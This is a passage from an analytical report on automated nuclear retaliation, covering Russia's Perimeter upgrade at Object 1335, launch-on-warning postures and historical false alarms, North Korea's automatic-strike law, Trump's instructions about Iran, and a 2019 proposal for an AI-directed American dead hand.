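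The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played the matter down. He pointed out that American submarines were always on duty and said that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

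Taken literally, Medvedev's reminder of the Dead Hand threatened only a country planning a nuclear attack on Russia. Trump treated it as a provocation, understandably, since it came during a quarrel about ultimatums and war. He was responding to several of Medvedev's statements, so nobody can say how much this one contributed to his reaction.

Neither man sent a costly signal. Medvedev did not command the nuclear forces, and his mentioning Perimeter changed nothing about it. Missile submarines are useful because they are hard to find, so Russia could not easily tell whether any had moved. The exchange does show that a Russian official can now make a threat just by naming the system. He doesn't have to claim that it is on, or even that it exists, and he can later deny that he meant anything by it.

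### What the journalists found at Object 1335

Fourteen months later, Perimeter was in the news again because of a command bunker that Russia had tried to keep secret. On 26 September 2026, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, the *Sunday Times*, and the Dossier Center, which the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky founded, published an investigation of the bunker, Object 1335, which is inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals.

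The bunker is one of the reserve command posts that could issue a launch order. According to a poster found by the Dossier Center, planners proposed it in 1981 as a backup central command post for the rocket forces, under the code name "Grot", and construction began in 1982. They chose the mountain partly because radio waves pass through its rock unusually well. In November 1983 Yarynich spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel there, while construction crews blasted the rock around him, and proved that a signal could get out.

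Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) describes how its reporters obtained the evidence by collecting more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military purchases during 2024. The authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, so the reporters used computer scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

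NV's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to 'Dead Hand' nuclear command system* (2026) reports that the Defence Ministry's orders for the site between 2018 and August 2024 included at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement, about 600 kilometres of electrical cable and filters against radioactive dust. Cooling equipment with a capacity of about 5 megawatts suggests that many transmitters and computers run inside. The records list at least 24 underground spaces, and satellite images appear to show work on six new entrances.

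Retired and serving officers had meanwhile written about the project in Russian publications. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, had helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to work on a new control component. He wrote in 2022 that the site was preparing to put the Perimeter automation system on experimental duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike" and that the system could work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode a person makes the final decision, but in the automatic mode nobody has to once the leadership has activated it.

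The Kremlin did not answer the journalists' questions.

### One upgrade, several readings

Danwatch's headline called the system "reactivated", and its report said analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant. The *Sunday Times* reported that President Putin had revived the programme as he prepared for the threat of a Western attack. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear expert at Stanford University, told Danwatch that the simplest explanation was that Russia was "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation".

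Podvig replied that Russia could not reactivate something it had never deactivated. He concluded from the poster's chronology that the bunker had been working for some time, and he found no sign that the upgrade had changed its function. He seems to be right about the word "reactivated", but Andreyev's statement indicates that something new went on duty in 2023, and Podvig accepts that the work probably expanded what the site can do. The purchase records don't show by how much, because the steel and cable would look the same whatever rules the launch equipment follows.

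Commentators were closer to agreeing that Russia was afraid, but they disagreed about whether its fear was reasonable. Christensen's *Afsløring af dommedagsplan* (2026), citing the *Sunday Times* interview, reports that Andy Weber, a Pentagon official under President Obama, thought Putin had always been paranoid about decapitation. Lewis pointed instead to real American capabilities. InternetUA's *Глибоко під Уралом ховають "Мертву руку"* (2026) quotes him in Ukrainian translation as unsurprised that Russia would bury more of its installations as conventional weapons became more accurate.

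The tunnels are equally consistent with both diagnoses, but the two call for different American responses. If Putin is paranoid, nothing the United States does will reassure him much. If he is reacting to accurate missiles and bunker-busting bombs, American weapons helped to cause the digging, and more of those weapons will probably cause more digging.

Podvig rejected the talk of paranoia because a command system that can survive an attack is a normal, even essential, part of having nuclear weapons. In effect, he thinks calm and frightened nuclear powers would upgrade such a bunker at similar rates, in which case the upgrade reveals little about Russia's state of mind. Weber unintentionally supported this when he said the expansion did not surprise him, since it matched a decade of growing Russian investment in missiles, warheads and command systems. Evidence that an observer fully expected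 shouldn't change his mind much. Weber may be right about Putin, but he would need evidence other than the bunker to know it.

The project's size is the best counterargument, because a calm government might replace old wiring and ventilation without digging what looks like a largely new bunker. But Russia was modernising its nuclear forces as a whole, and the original site dates from the 1980s.

The documented orders for Object 1335 peaked in 2020 and 2021 and ran only to August 2024, so the American bombing of Iran's underground nuclear sites in June 2025 did not prompt them. Tom Røseth, who teaches at Norway's defence academy, connected the fortification with the bunker-busting bombs used in that attack, and Russian planners may well have feared such bombs earlier.

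The Russian government's newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, carried the story, including Røseth's comment, the day after Danwatch did. Its article, *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Есина, 2026), did not dispute the findings. It added that an autonomous system based on artificial intelligence decides whether to launch the command missiles, and that leaders can set the system on a timer so that it acts unless somebody switches it off. That timer closely resembles the design the engineers abandoned, according to Podvig's book.

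A foreign government can't tell from this whether the newspaper revealed a new feature, repeated an old legend or exaggerated on purpose. All three would serve Russia in the same way. Foreign journalists had given the Dead Hand the publicity Yarynich wanted, and the Kremlin could benefit without confirming anything. The newspaper also said the system was doing its job, since nobody was even thinking of a nuclear attack on Russia. The system could hardly have deterred anyone in its first years, when the people it was meant to deter did not know about it.

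Khalin's remark about automatic mode produced the sharpest disagreement about control. Khodorkovsky considers the difference between automatic mode and human control enormous, because a person can hesitate, question the information and check it again. Podvig thinks it matters little at this stage of the sequence whether an officer deep inside a mountain sees a red light and turns a key, or the signal from the red light goes straight to the key's circuit.

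Podvig's argument is strongest if the officer has no information beyond what the equipment shows him, which may be the case when communications are cut. Even then, he might distrust a reading that made no sense, so the human step could prevent some mistakes. The human step also affects how others see the system. Members of the British public in the Estonia experiments thought an accidental launch more likely when a computer made the final decision, so Khalin's claim may make Russia look less in control of its weapons even if Podvig is right that the capability is old.

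Podvig worries about automation at an earlier stage, when the early-warning data need assessing and the leadership has to decide on the preliminary command. Yarynich's book describes an incident at this stage in which the rocket forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the command as an error. Their judgement made the system safer, but it also meant Soviet commanders could not count on every division to obey.

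## Launch on warning: a posture seen from the other side

A state that launches on warning fires its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. A person would still give the order, but leaders would have so few minutes to decide, and would depend so heavily on computers, that a rival may wonder how much of the decision is really theirs.

### From detection to decision

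A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. The table compares the Soviet procedure with the American one of 1980. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the Soviet procedure, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the American one from declassified documents.

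| Stage | Soviet Union, 1980s | United States, 1980 | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars report launches, and computers grade the threat from "a single target" to "a massive launch" | Satellites and radars send data to the warning centre, NORAD, and some of it to three other command centres | Machines |
| First check | Duty officers compare the alarm with other data, but the gravest alarms may go to the General Staff automatically | Duty officers at the four centres hold a Missile Display Conference | Mostly people |
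| Senior review | The General Staff sets up a call with the country's leader and the defence minister | A Threat Assessment Conference brings in officers up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | People |
| Decision | The leaders issue a preliminary command and then, if they choose, a launch order | The president joins a Missile Attack Conference | People |

American officers held 1,500 to 2,000 Missile Display Conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, of which fewer than 100 a year concerned a possible threat to North America. Nobody had called a Missile Attack Conference by 1980, and probably nobody has since.

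After the decision, the process is automated again. A former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces said that a launch decision took 13 seconds to reach every site, according to the National Security Archive (2018), an American group that publishes declassified documents.

The Soviet supreme commander could not send a launch order until the warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order staff to create the signal manually. This stopped a leader from starting a war alone, but a false alarm could remove one of the safeguards.

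### Having the option, planning around it and declaring it

A rival can infer from a state's radars, satellites and ready missiles that the state is able to launch on warning. Whether it plans to do so is secret, and its declarations may be untrue.

| | Has the option | Plans around it | Declares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Yes, but with very little time to decide | Mainly ride-out, then launch under attack from the early 1980s | No |
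| Russia | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in its 2020 and 2024 doctrines |
| United States | Yes | Says it does not rely on it | Says it keeps the option |
| China | Increasingly | Moving that way, according to the Pentagon | No, but it calls for better early warning and faster reaction |

Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. According to Podvig, the main reasons were that American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, and that the Soviet Union had no radars near the United States that could have spotted an attack early. The Soviet Union also did not need many of its missiles to survive. In one document, planners expected only about 15% of mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

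In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch under attack, which Podvig uses to mean retaliating after the first explosions but while other warheads are still on their way. American officials often use the same phrase for a launch before anything has landed. The 2001 chapter, however, describes launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine. Specialists with access to memoirs and interviews find it hard to settle which option the Soviets favored, so American analysts at the time could hardly have been sure.

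Moscow did not try to explain its procedures to Washington, and Podvig doubts that it would have succeeded. When the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, it met considerable scepticism. The United States had seen the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability.

Russia has since done the reverse, declaring the option without showing that its plans depend on it. Its 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use on "receipt of reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. The November 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other "air and space attack means", and does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear. Podvig thinks that Russia may only want to make an attacker less certain, and that its basic procedures have probably stayed the same. A NATO planner can't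 rely on that, and has to consider how a large conventional air raid would look on Russian screens.

American governments have repeatedly refused to rule the option out. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said that the United States could launch during an attack but did not depend on doing so, because its forces could survive a first strike. But at least one Soviet expert, Viktor Surikov, who had spent 30 years building and testing missiles, concluded from American forces that the United States planned to strike first in a crisis to limit the damage to itself. He told an American interviewer that if the interviewer denied this, he was either ignorant or lying. The interviewer admitted that American analysts had studied the advantages of striking first.

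China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Its 2015 defence white paper also called for better strategic early warning and faster reaction. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces describe a move towards what the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike", supported by new missile silos, radars and satellites. The Pentagon treats this as a form of launch on warning. Launching on warning is compatible with China's promise only if the warning is correct, because a launch after a false alarm would be first use even if Chinese leaders believed they were under attack.

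### Deterrent or hazard

The case for launch on warning is that an attacker can't expect to destroy missiles that may already have left. Suppose a state has 400 missiles in silos and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of them. If the state rides out the attack, it has 40 left. If the attacker sees a 50% chance that the state will launch in time, it must expect an average of 220 missiles in return. The posture helps if an attacker would accept retaliation by 40 missiles but not by 220. It adds nothing if 40 are enough to deter the attacker, and Soviet planners seem to have thought about their mobile launchers in this way.

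The case against launch on warning is that a rival's safety depends on the quality of the other side's sensors, and on how tense the situation is when they fail. Suppose a warning system detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is one in ten million, an alarm is almost certainly false. In a crisis, when the officers on duty put the chance at one in a thousand, the same alarm is about as likely to be real as false.

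| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After a second, independent system agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 99.9% |

A rival that moves bombers or holds a large exercise during a crisis makes a false alarm more dangerous, even if it does not intend to attack. Knowing this could make it more careful. But a rival that expects a launch sooner or later may instead want to blind the sensors or strike first. Attacking the sensors is itself risky. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Russian doctrine by 2001 allowed for a nuclear first strike in response to an attack on key parts of the early-warning system.

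The last column of the table also assumes that the two systems fail independently, which is not always true.

### The American false alarms of June 1980

At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, a duty officer ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

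The display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later another screen, probably at the Pentagon, showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. By then every command post believed the data were false, but an officer still called a Threat Assessment Conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended after 33 minutes, by which time real missiles would have arrived.

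A faulty 47-cent chip inserted the digit 2 at random into a message that NORAD sent continuously to test its circuits. The error reached several command centres at once, so a second screen showing an attack was not independent evidence. On 6 June, after technicians tried to reproduce the error, the false missiles reappeared and Strategic Air Command again told its crews to start their engines.

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little. The officers could see data from the satellites and some radars, which showed no attack, yet they gave weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists required them to respond to it. He thinks the technology mattered less than the assumption behind the checklists, which was that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute.

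Soviet intelligence could have detected, at most, the engines starting and the command aircraft taking off, not the numbers on the screens. A country might also take those steps before attacking. Podvig worked from American documents, so his account doesn't establish whether Moscow noticed.

Soviet officials formed a general view that American nuclear operators and warning systems were unreliable. In January 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, told a West German politician that the person at the nuclear button could be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict". He also claimed that Americans had fired rockets at flocks of geese. According to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted in 1985 that American computers often mistook geese or forest fires for a Soviet attack. He concluded that Soviet leaders should be just as sceptical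 of warning systems built by their own scientists.

### Petrov's alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service the previous December reported one missile launch from the United States, and then several more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, found no visual confirmation and reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to attack without warning, and that if they did, they would send more than a handful of missiles. He also knew the system was new and unreliable. Investigators later blamed software that had misread difficult lighting conditions.

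Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently gone to the General Staff automatically, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. There is no evidence that they considered acting on it. Even if they had, they would at most have asked the leadership for a preliminary command, which does not launch missiles. Earlier false alarms had also ended without a launch. In January 1978 a commander showing off his radar station to a party official ran a training program that simulated a Chinese attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

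The United States had nothing to observe during the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, because Soviet forces did not react. Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, described the incident in a Russian military journal in 1993. An American who had known about it at the time might have learned that Soviet sensors could falsely indicate an attack and that Soviet officers did not trust them. The officers' distrust would have been reassuring, but it might not last. Officers are likely to trust a better system more, so they may be less willing to overrule it in the rare cases when it fails.

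### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a research rocket towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than anything previously launched from the site, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

That day the Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had no such defences in the area, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear suitcase, the terminal linking the president to the military command, to talk to his commanders during the incident. Podvig doubts that he did. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that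 officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after the incident.

Foreign governments therefore learned of the decision-making mainly from Yeltsin's boast, which he could have made whether or not it was true. Either the boast was true and a research rocket had set off the procedure for nuclear war, or Yeltsin wanted the world to think he had been alert and in charge. Norway had good reason in both cases to change how it announced launches, and did so.

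### RYAN: inferring intentions from indicators

Radars and satellites could give Soviet leaders only minutes of warning, so the KGB hoped to gain days by finding signs that the United States had decided to attack. In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The programme became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

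In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its stations in the West to watch the offices where officials would make nuclear decisions, the places where they might shelter, and the stocks in blood banks. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, examines East German files on the programme. Soviet and East German officers eventually compiled 292 indicators. They included activity in the White House car park and the treatment of important documents at the National Archives. Others, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war.

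Long lists like this one produce coincidences. If each of 292 independent indicators has a 1% chance of appearing in any fortnight for an innocent reason, about three will appear in an average fortnight, and the chance of at least one is 95%. An analyst therefore needs to know which indicators matter most and how often each appears in peacetime. Fischer found no sign that the KGB or the East Germans had ranked or weighted the indicators, or had properly considered how to avoid false alarms.

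The reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Moscow then grew alarmed and asked for more.

The KGB also tried to calculate the danger. According to American intelligence, it built a computer model that combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of data into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB considered the country safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

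The model's basic flaw was the assumption that the United States might attack if it became much stronger. A poor Soviet harvest or a new American computer industry could therefore move the score closer to the danger line without any change in American intentions. The KGB was counting evidence that would have looked the same whether or not Washington was planning a war.

Sources disagree about how much anyone relied on the computer. American intelligence believed that the model had been running since 1979 and that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, received monthly reports from it. Miles, working mainly from East German and Czechoslovak archives, found that RYAN as a whole was still a research project in 1983. That autumn the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, the East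 German spy chief, later called the programme a waste of time.

### The war scare of 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky later said that Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November, warning of an alert at American bases that might mean the countdown to a first strike had begun. Some historians have concluded that the exercise nearly started a nuclear war.

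Some Soviet forces did react. Viktor Yesin, then a rocket forces officer, said that his and other nuclear units went on combat alert and received updates on the exercise every six or eight hours. "We knew that NATO was doing an exercise", he recalled, but they could not completely rule out a real strike. On 19 November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming harder to distinguish from preparations for an attack. The National Security Archive considers these statements evidence of real fear in the military and the Politburo.

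Miles disagrees. Warsaw Pact intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance and had a spy at NATO headquarters who saw no sign of preparations for war. The alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. The Politburo discussed domestic matters when it met on 15 November. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram. Ustinov's article is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union was campaigning against new American missiles in Europe and had a reason to make NATO sound dangerous.

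Andropov was seriously ill that autumn, so the Politburo's records may not settle the matter. The National Security Archive argues that he made the important decisions with advisers at his hospital bed. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that most of the men he would have summoned later denied there had been a scare.

Both sides of the debate sometimes use the same evidence. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East German state security that Washington was preparing for war but unwilling to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to win without fighting, and added, "Maybe I am wrong." Miles takes this to mean that Andropov understood American caution, whereas the National Security Archive takes it to mean that he thought an attack was possible. Both can be right, since a leader may consider an attack unlikely and still order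 his spies to look for one.

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared American superiority and worried about war by miscalculation. The CIA (1997) also concluded that the fear was closer to genuine than to propaganda. It is much less clear that any senior official expected an attack that November. The National Security Archive itself acknowledges that there is no evidence Moscow was about to launch. But Miles relies heavily on records from Soviet allies and on later interviews, and the KGB's archives in Moscow remain largely closed.

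American officials also had to interpret the Soviet reaction. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, saw the Soviet alert during the exercise and advised against raising American readiness in response. In May 1984, US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A presidential advisory board disagreed in 1990, finding that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger" without meaning to.

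The agencies may have been right about November, but dismissing real Soviet fear would have been much more dangerous than believing a pretense. Believing a pretense would have given the Soviets a small propaganda gain, while dismissing real fear might have let the next exercise come closer to a threshold that nobody in Washington knew about. President Reagan seems to have thought along these lines. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that somebody ought to tell them the United States had no such intention.

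## Automatic retaliation announced in public: North Korea and the United States

North Korea announced an automatic nuclear response in peacetime, by passing a law, whereas in 1985 Oleg Belyakov wanted Moscow to tell its adversary about one once a crisis had begun. On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament adopted a nuclear policy under which "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". 19FortyFive, an American defence site, called this provision the most important new declaration in the law.

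In May 2026 several news outlets mistook two different texts for one and reported that North Korea had just put the automatic strike into its constitution.

### What each text contains

| | Nuclear law, September 2022 | Constitution, revised March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands | Kim Jong Un, who has "monolithic command" | Kim Jong Un, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission |
| Role of the nuclear command body | It assists Kim | Kim "may delegate" authority to use nuclear weapons to it |
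| Automatic strike | Yes, if an attack endangers the command system | No mention |

The right-hand column is based on North Korea Leadership Watch's English translation, *DPRK Constitution 2026*. Article 56 calls the country a "responsible nuclear-weapon state", and Article 89 covers command and delegation. Neither article provides for an automatic strike or specifies when Kim may delegate.

The confusion is understandable, because reporters in May had to rely on a text and briefings from South Korea. North Korea's constitution had been offline since March 2024, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). Fox News described the revised policy with a sentence that opens almost exactly like the 2022 clause. *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* (Bulin) described the power to delegate correctly, but its headline refers to an automatic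 strike instead. North Korea published the text only in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026).

Specialists disagree about whether delegation was new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) says this is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegating nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), from an American website about North Korea, argues that such plans have probably existed for years and that the 2022 law already included them. Both can be right, because the 2022 clause does not use the word "delegate", but a strike under a plan "decided in advance" may mean that officers already have their orders.

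The Institute for the Study of War translates Article 89 as stating that Kim "may" delegate, but at one point paraphrases it as stating that he "should". "Should" would suggest that officers will hold launch authority in a crisis, whereas with "may" a foreign government has to guess whether Kim has ever used the power.

### The attack that North Korea fears

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has plans to attack the North's nuclear forces and leaders with conventional ones. The Kill Chain plan is to destroy missiles before launch, and the Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation plan is to strike the leadership and main military sites. When the 2022 law passed, Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*.

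In late February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. North Korea's parliament revised the constitution less than a month later. The killing can't explain the automatic clause, which was already more than three years old. It might have influenced the clause on delegation, but according to 38 North, the published constitution probably combines the March changes with others from earlier sessions, so that clause may also predate the strikes.

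Khamenei's death makes Kim's fear of decapitation look more reasonable, but a country can prepare for the loss of its leader by delegating command instead of automating retaliation. bne IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* reports that Iran had done this by splitting the Revolutionary Guard into 31 parts that could fight by themselves.

### What "automatically" could mean

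| Possible meaning | Who takes the last step | What North Korea would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standing orders | Officers in missile units | Warheads and any launch codes already with the units |
| A named deputy | A senior official | An official who survives and can reach the units |
| A system like Perimeter | Officers in a protected command post | A bunker, sensors and a way to relay the order |
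| A fully automatic system | Nobody | Sensors that can recognise an attack on the leadership, wired to the launchers |

Ankit Panda, an American expert on nuclear weapons, suggested the second meaning in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses suggested the third in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists. Lee thought that reading delegation into the clause might be excessive, and that North Korea would probably try to build something like Perimeter in the long term. The constitution has since openly permitted delegation, which weakens Lee's first point. Perimeter kept people in the sequence, so a North Korean copy would be semi-automatic.

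North Korea's trigger for retaliation makes full automation even harder. The Soviet procedure required nuclear explosions, but North Korea's condition is only that an attack has placed the command system "in danger". The attack it fears most would probably be conventional, so sensors for radiation or a nuclear flash would not detect it. A machine would have to distinguish a missile aimed at Kim's bunker from one aimed at a nearby radar, and Lee describes the country's early-warning system as weak. "Automatic" retaliation therefore most likely means standing orders or a named deputy, at least for now.

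### What the clause tells South Korea

The clause addresses doubt about whether North Korean officers would retaliate if Kim were killed. Kim may be willing to use nuclear weapons, but officers who outlived him might prefer to bargain for their lives. The law is supposed to convince South Korea that they would fire anyway.

North Korea's law does little to commit it to automatic retaliation. Article 90 of the constitution lets Kim veto laws, and parliament can no longer remove him. After his death, officers who disobeyed would have to fear only his successor, if there was one. The law may still have some effect, because it gives each commander a reason to expect the others to fire.

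Suppose South Korea's president is considering a strike on Kim solely to prevent a nuclear attack, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the officers would launch if Kim were killed. The strike reduces the danger only if the chance that Kim himself will launch is above 20%. If the clause raises the president's estimate for the officers to 60%, the chance that Kim will launch must be above 60%. The clause therefore protects Kim well in a minor crisis but poorly when South Korea is almost certain that he is about to launch, which is when it would be most tempted to kill him.

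The clause reveals little about North Korea's aims. A regime that only wanted to survive would adopt it, and so would one that wanted to provoke its neighbour without risking its leader's life. The Institute for the Study of War warns that a command system able to survive a strike could embolden North Korea. Other evidence is more useful but conflicting. The Korea Times (2026) quoted a scholar who saw a basis for "peaceful coexistence" in the new constitution because it contains no hostile language about the South. But at a party congress in February 2026, the leadership threatened South Korea with "complete collapse" over "mischievous acts", according to 38 North's *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (2026). The 2022 law also permits pre-emptive nuclear strikes.

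North Korea makes two conflicting claims about control of its nuclear weapons. Kim Jong Un has to convince his own officers that he alone commands the weapons, and his enemies that the weapons will be launched even if he cannot give the order.

The vague trigger also weakens assurance. Chad O'Carroll, the founder of NK News, suggested that the law's ambiguity was meant to make American and South Korean planners hesitate over a wider range of actions. It may do so, but planners also can't be sure that restraint will protect them, because a cyberattack on military communications or an air strike during a border clash might count as endangering the command system.

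### How analysts and governments responded

In 2022, South Korea's defence ministry and the White House both publicly repeated that they wanted the North to give up its nuclear weapons. Panda, in NK News' *North Korea’s new nuclear law drives nail in the coffin of denuclearization*, thought the law gave more official detail about nuclear command than any earlier statement but did not fundamentally change the North's strategy.

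American analysts have mostly read the clause as a defence against decapitation. South Korean analysts often accept that reading but also see a more threatening purpose. Lee thought the law could be a step towards nuclear brinkmanship. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean diplomatic institute IFANS, treats it as part of a posture for fighting a nuclear war. The difference may partly reflect geography, since South Korea is the nearest target.

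In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) draws the most worrying practical conclusion, that South Korea should build an AI-driven "kill web" of satellites and drone swarms. The system would recognise mobile missile launchers automatically and cut the delay between finding and attacking them to almost nothing. Han considers the North's arsenal, which he puts at 60 to 100 weapons, an offensive tool.

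That might reduce the damage in a war, but it would also give Kim more reason to delegate early. If he did so in a crisis, commanders would probably move their launchers out of known bases to protect them. South Korea could detect the movement and mistake it for preparations to fire. North Korea could then mistake a strike on the launchers for the attack on its command system that the law describes.

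### Trump's instructions about Iran

President Trump has also announced retaliation if Iran assassinates him. In February 2025, while signing a memorandum to increase pressure on Iran, he told reporters, "I've left instructions if they do it, they get obliterated" (South China Morning Post, *Trump says he’s given instructions Iran be obliterated if it assassinates him*).

In July 2026, after months of war, Trump went further and posted that 1,000 missiles were aimed at Iran and that thousands more would follow if its government killed him or tried to. Orders for an attack lasting at least a year had "already been given", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens complete decimation of Iran if assassinated*.

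Carrying out this threat would be up to a person, not a machine. Weissert (2026) explains in *Trump hints at a ‘dead man’s switch’ if Iran assassinates him* that Vice President JD Vance would instantly become commander in chief and could follow the instructions, change them or ignore them. Garrett Graff, who wrote a book on American plans for surviving a nuclear war, doubted that standing orders to attack would be legal. He thought it would make more sense for Trump simply to tell Vance what he wanted.

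Iran had good reason to expect retaliation anyway. The United States had already fired missiles at it many times, and in 2024 the Biden administration had quietly warned Iran that it would treat an attack on Trump, then the opposing party's candidate, as an act of war. That warning did not depend on instructions left by a dead president. Trump's instructions mainly added a claim about the scale of the response, which is the part Vance could most easily change. If an attempt failed, Trump could give the order himself.

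The stated trigger is defensive, but Iran had little assurance that holding back would keep it safe. American and Israeli forces had killed its leader in February, and the two sides had just begun trading strikes again. Hours after Trump's post, the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said that revenge for his father "must certainly be carried out". His statement doesn't prove that the threat failed, because he was speaking in the week of his father's funeral and could hardly have said anything milder.

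The weakest point of a truly automatic version would be control. Trump survived two domestic assassination attempts during the 2024 campaign, and in April 2026 a gunman stormed a dinner he was attending. An automatic response to his death would have to identify who was responsible, which can take investigators weeks. Without a person to wait for their findings, anyone who wanted a larger war could start one by killing Trump and leaving evidence that pointed to Iran. Vance's freedom to decide makes the threat less certain, but it protects both countries from retaliation based on false evidence.

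### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for an automated response system in *America Needs a Dead Hand*, available from Air University. Their argument starts from the shrinking time a president has to decide. A submarine-launched missile gives about 15 minutes of warning, and a hypersonic cruise missile might give only six. A president might not be able to understand the attack, choose a response and transmit the order before losing the means to do so.

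They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, decide which approved response fitted it and direct the launch. They pointed out that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would assess the threat and select the response itself.

They also listed three alternatives: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first if intelligence showed an attack was imminent, and missiles close enough to rivals to put those rivals under the same time pressure. They did not insist on the AI option and acknowledged its main technical problem, which is that nobody can practise nuclear war over and over, as the program AlphaGo Zero did to master the board game Go.

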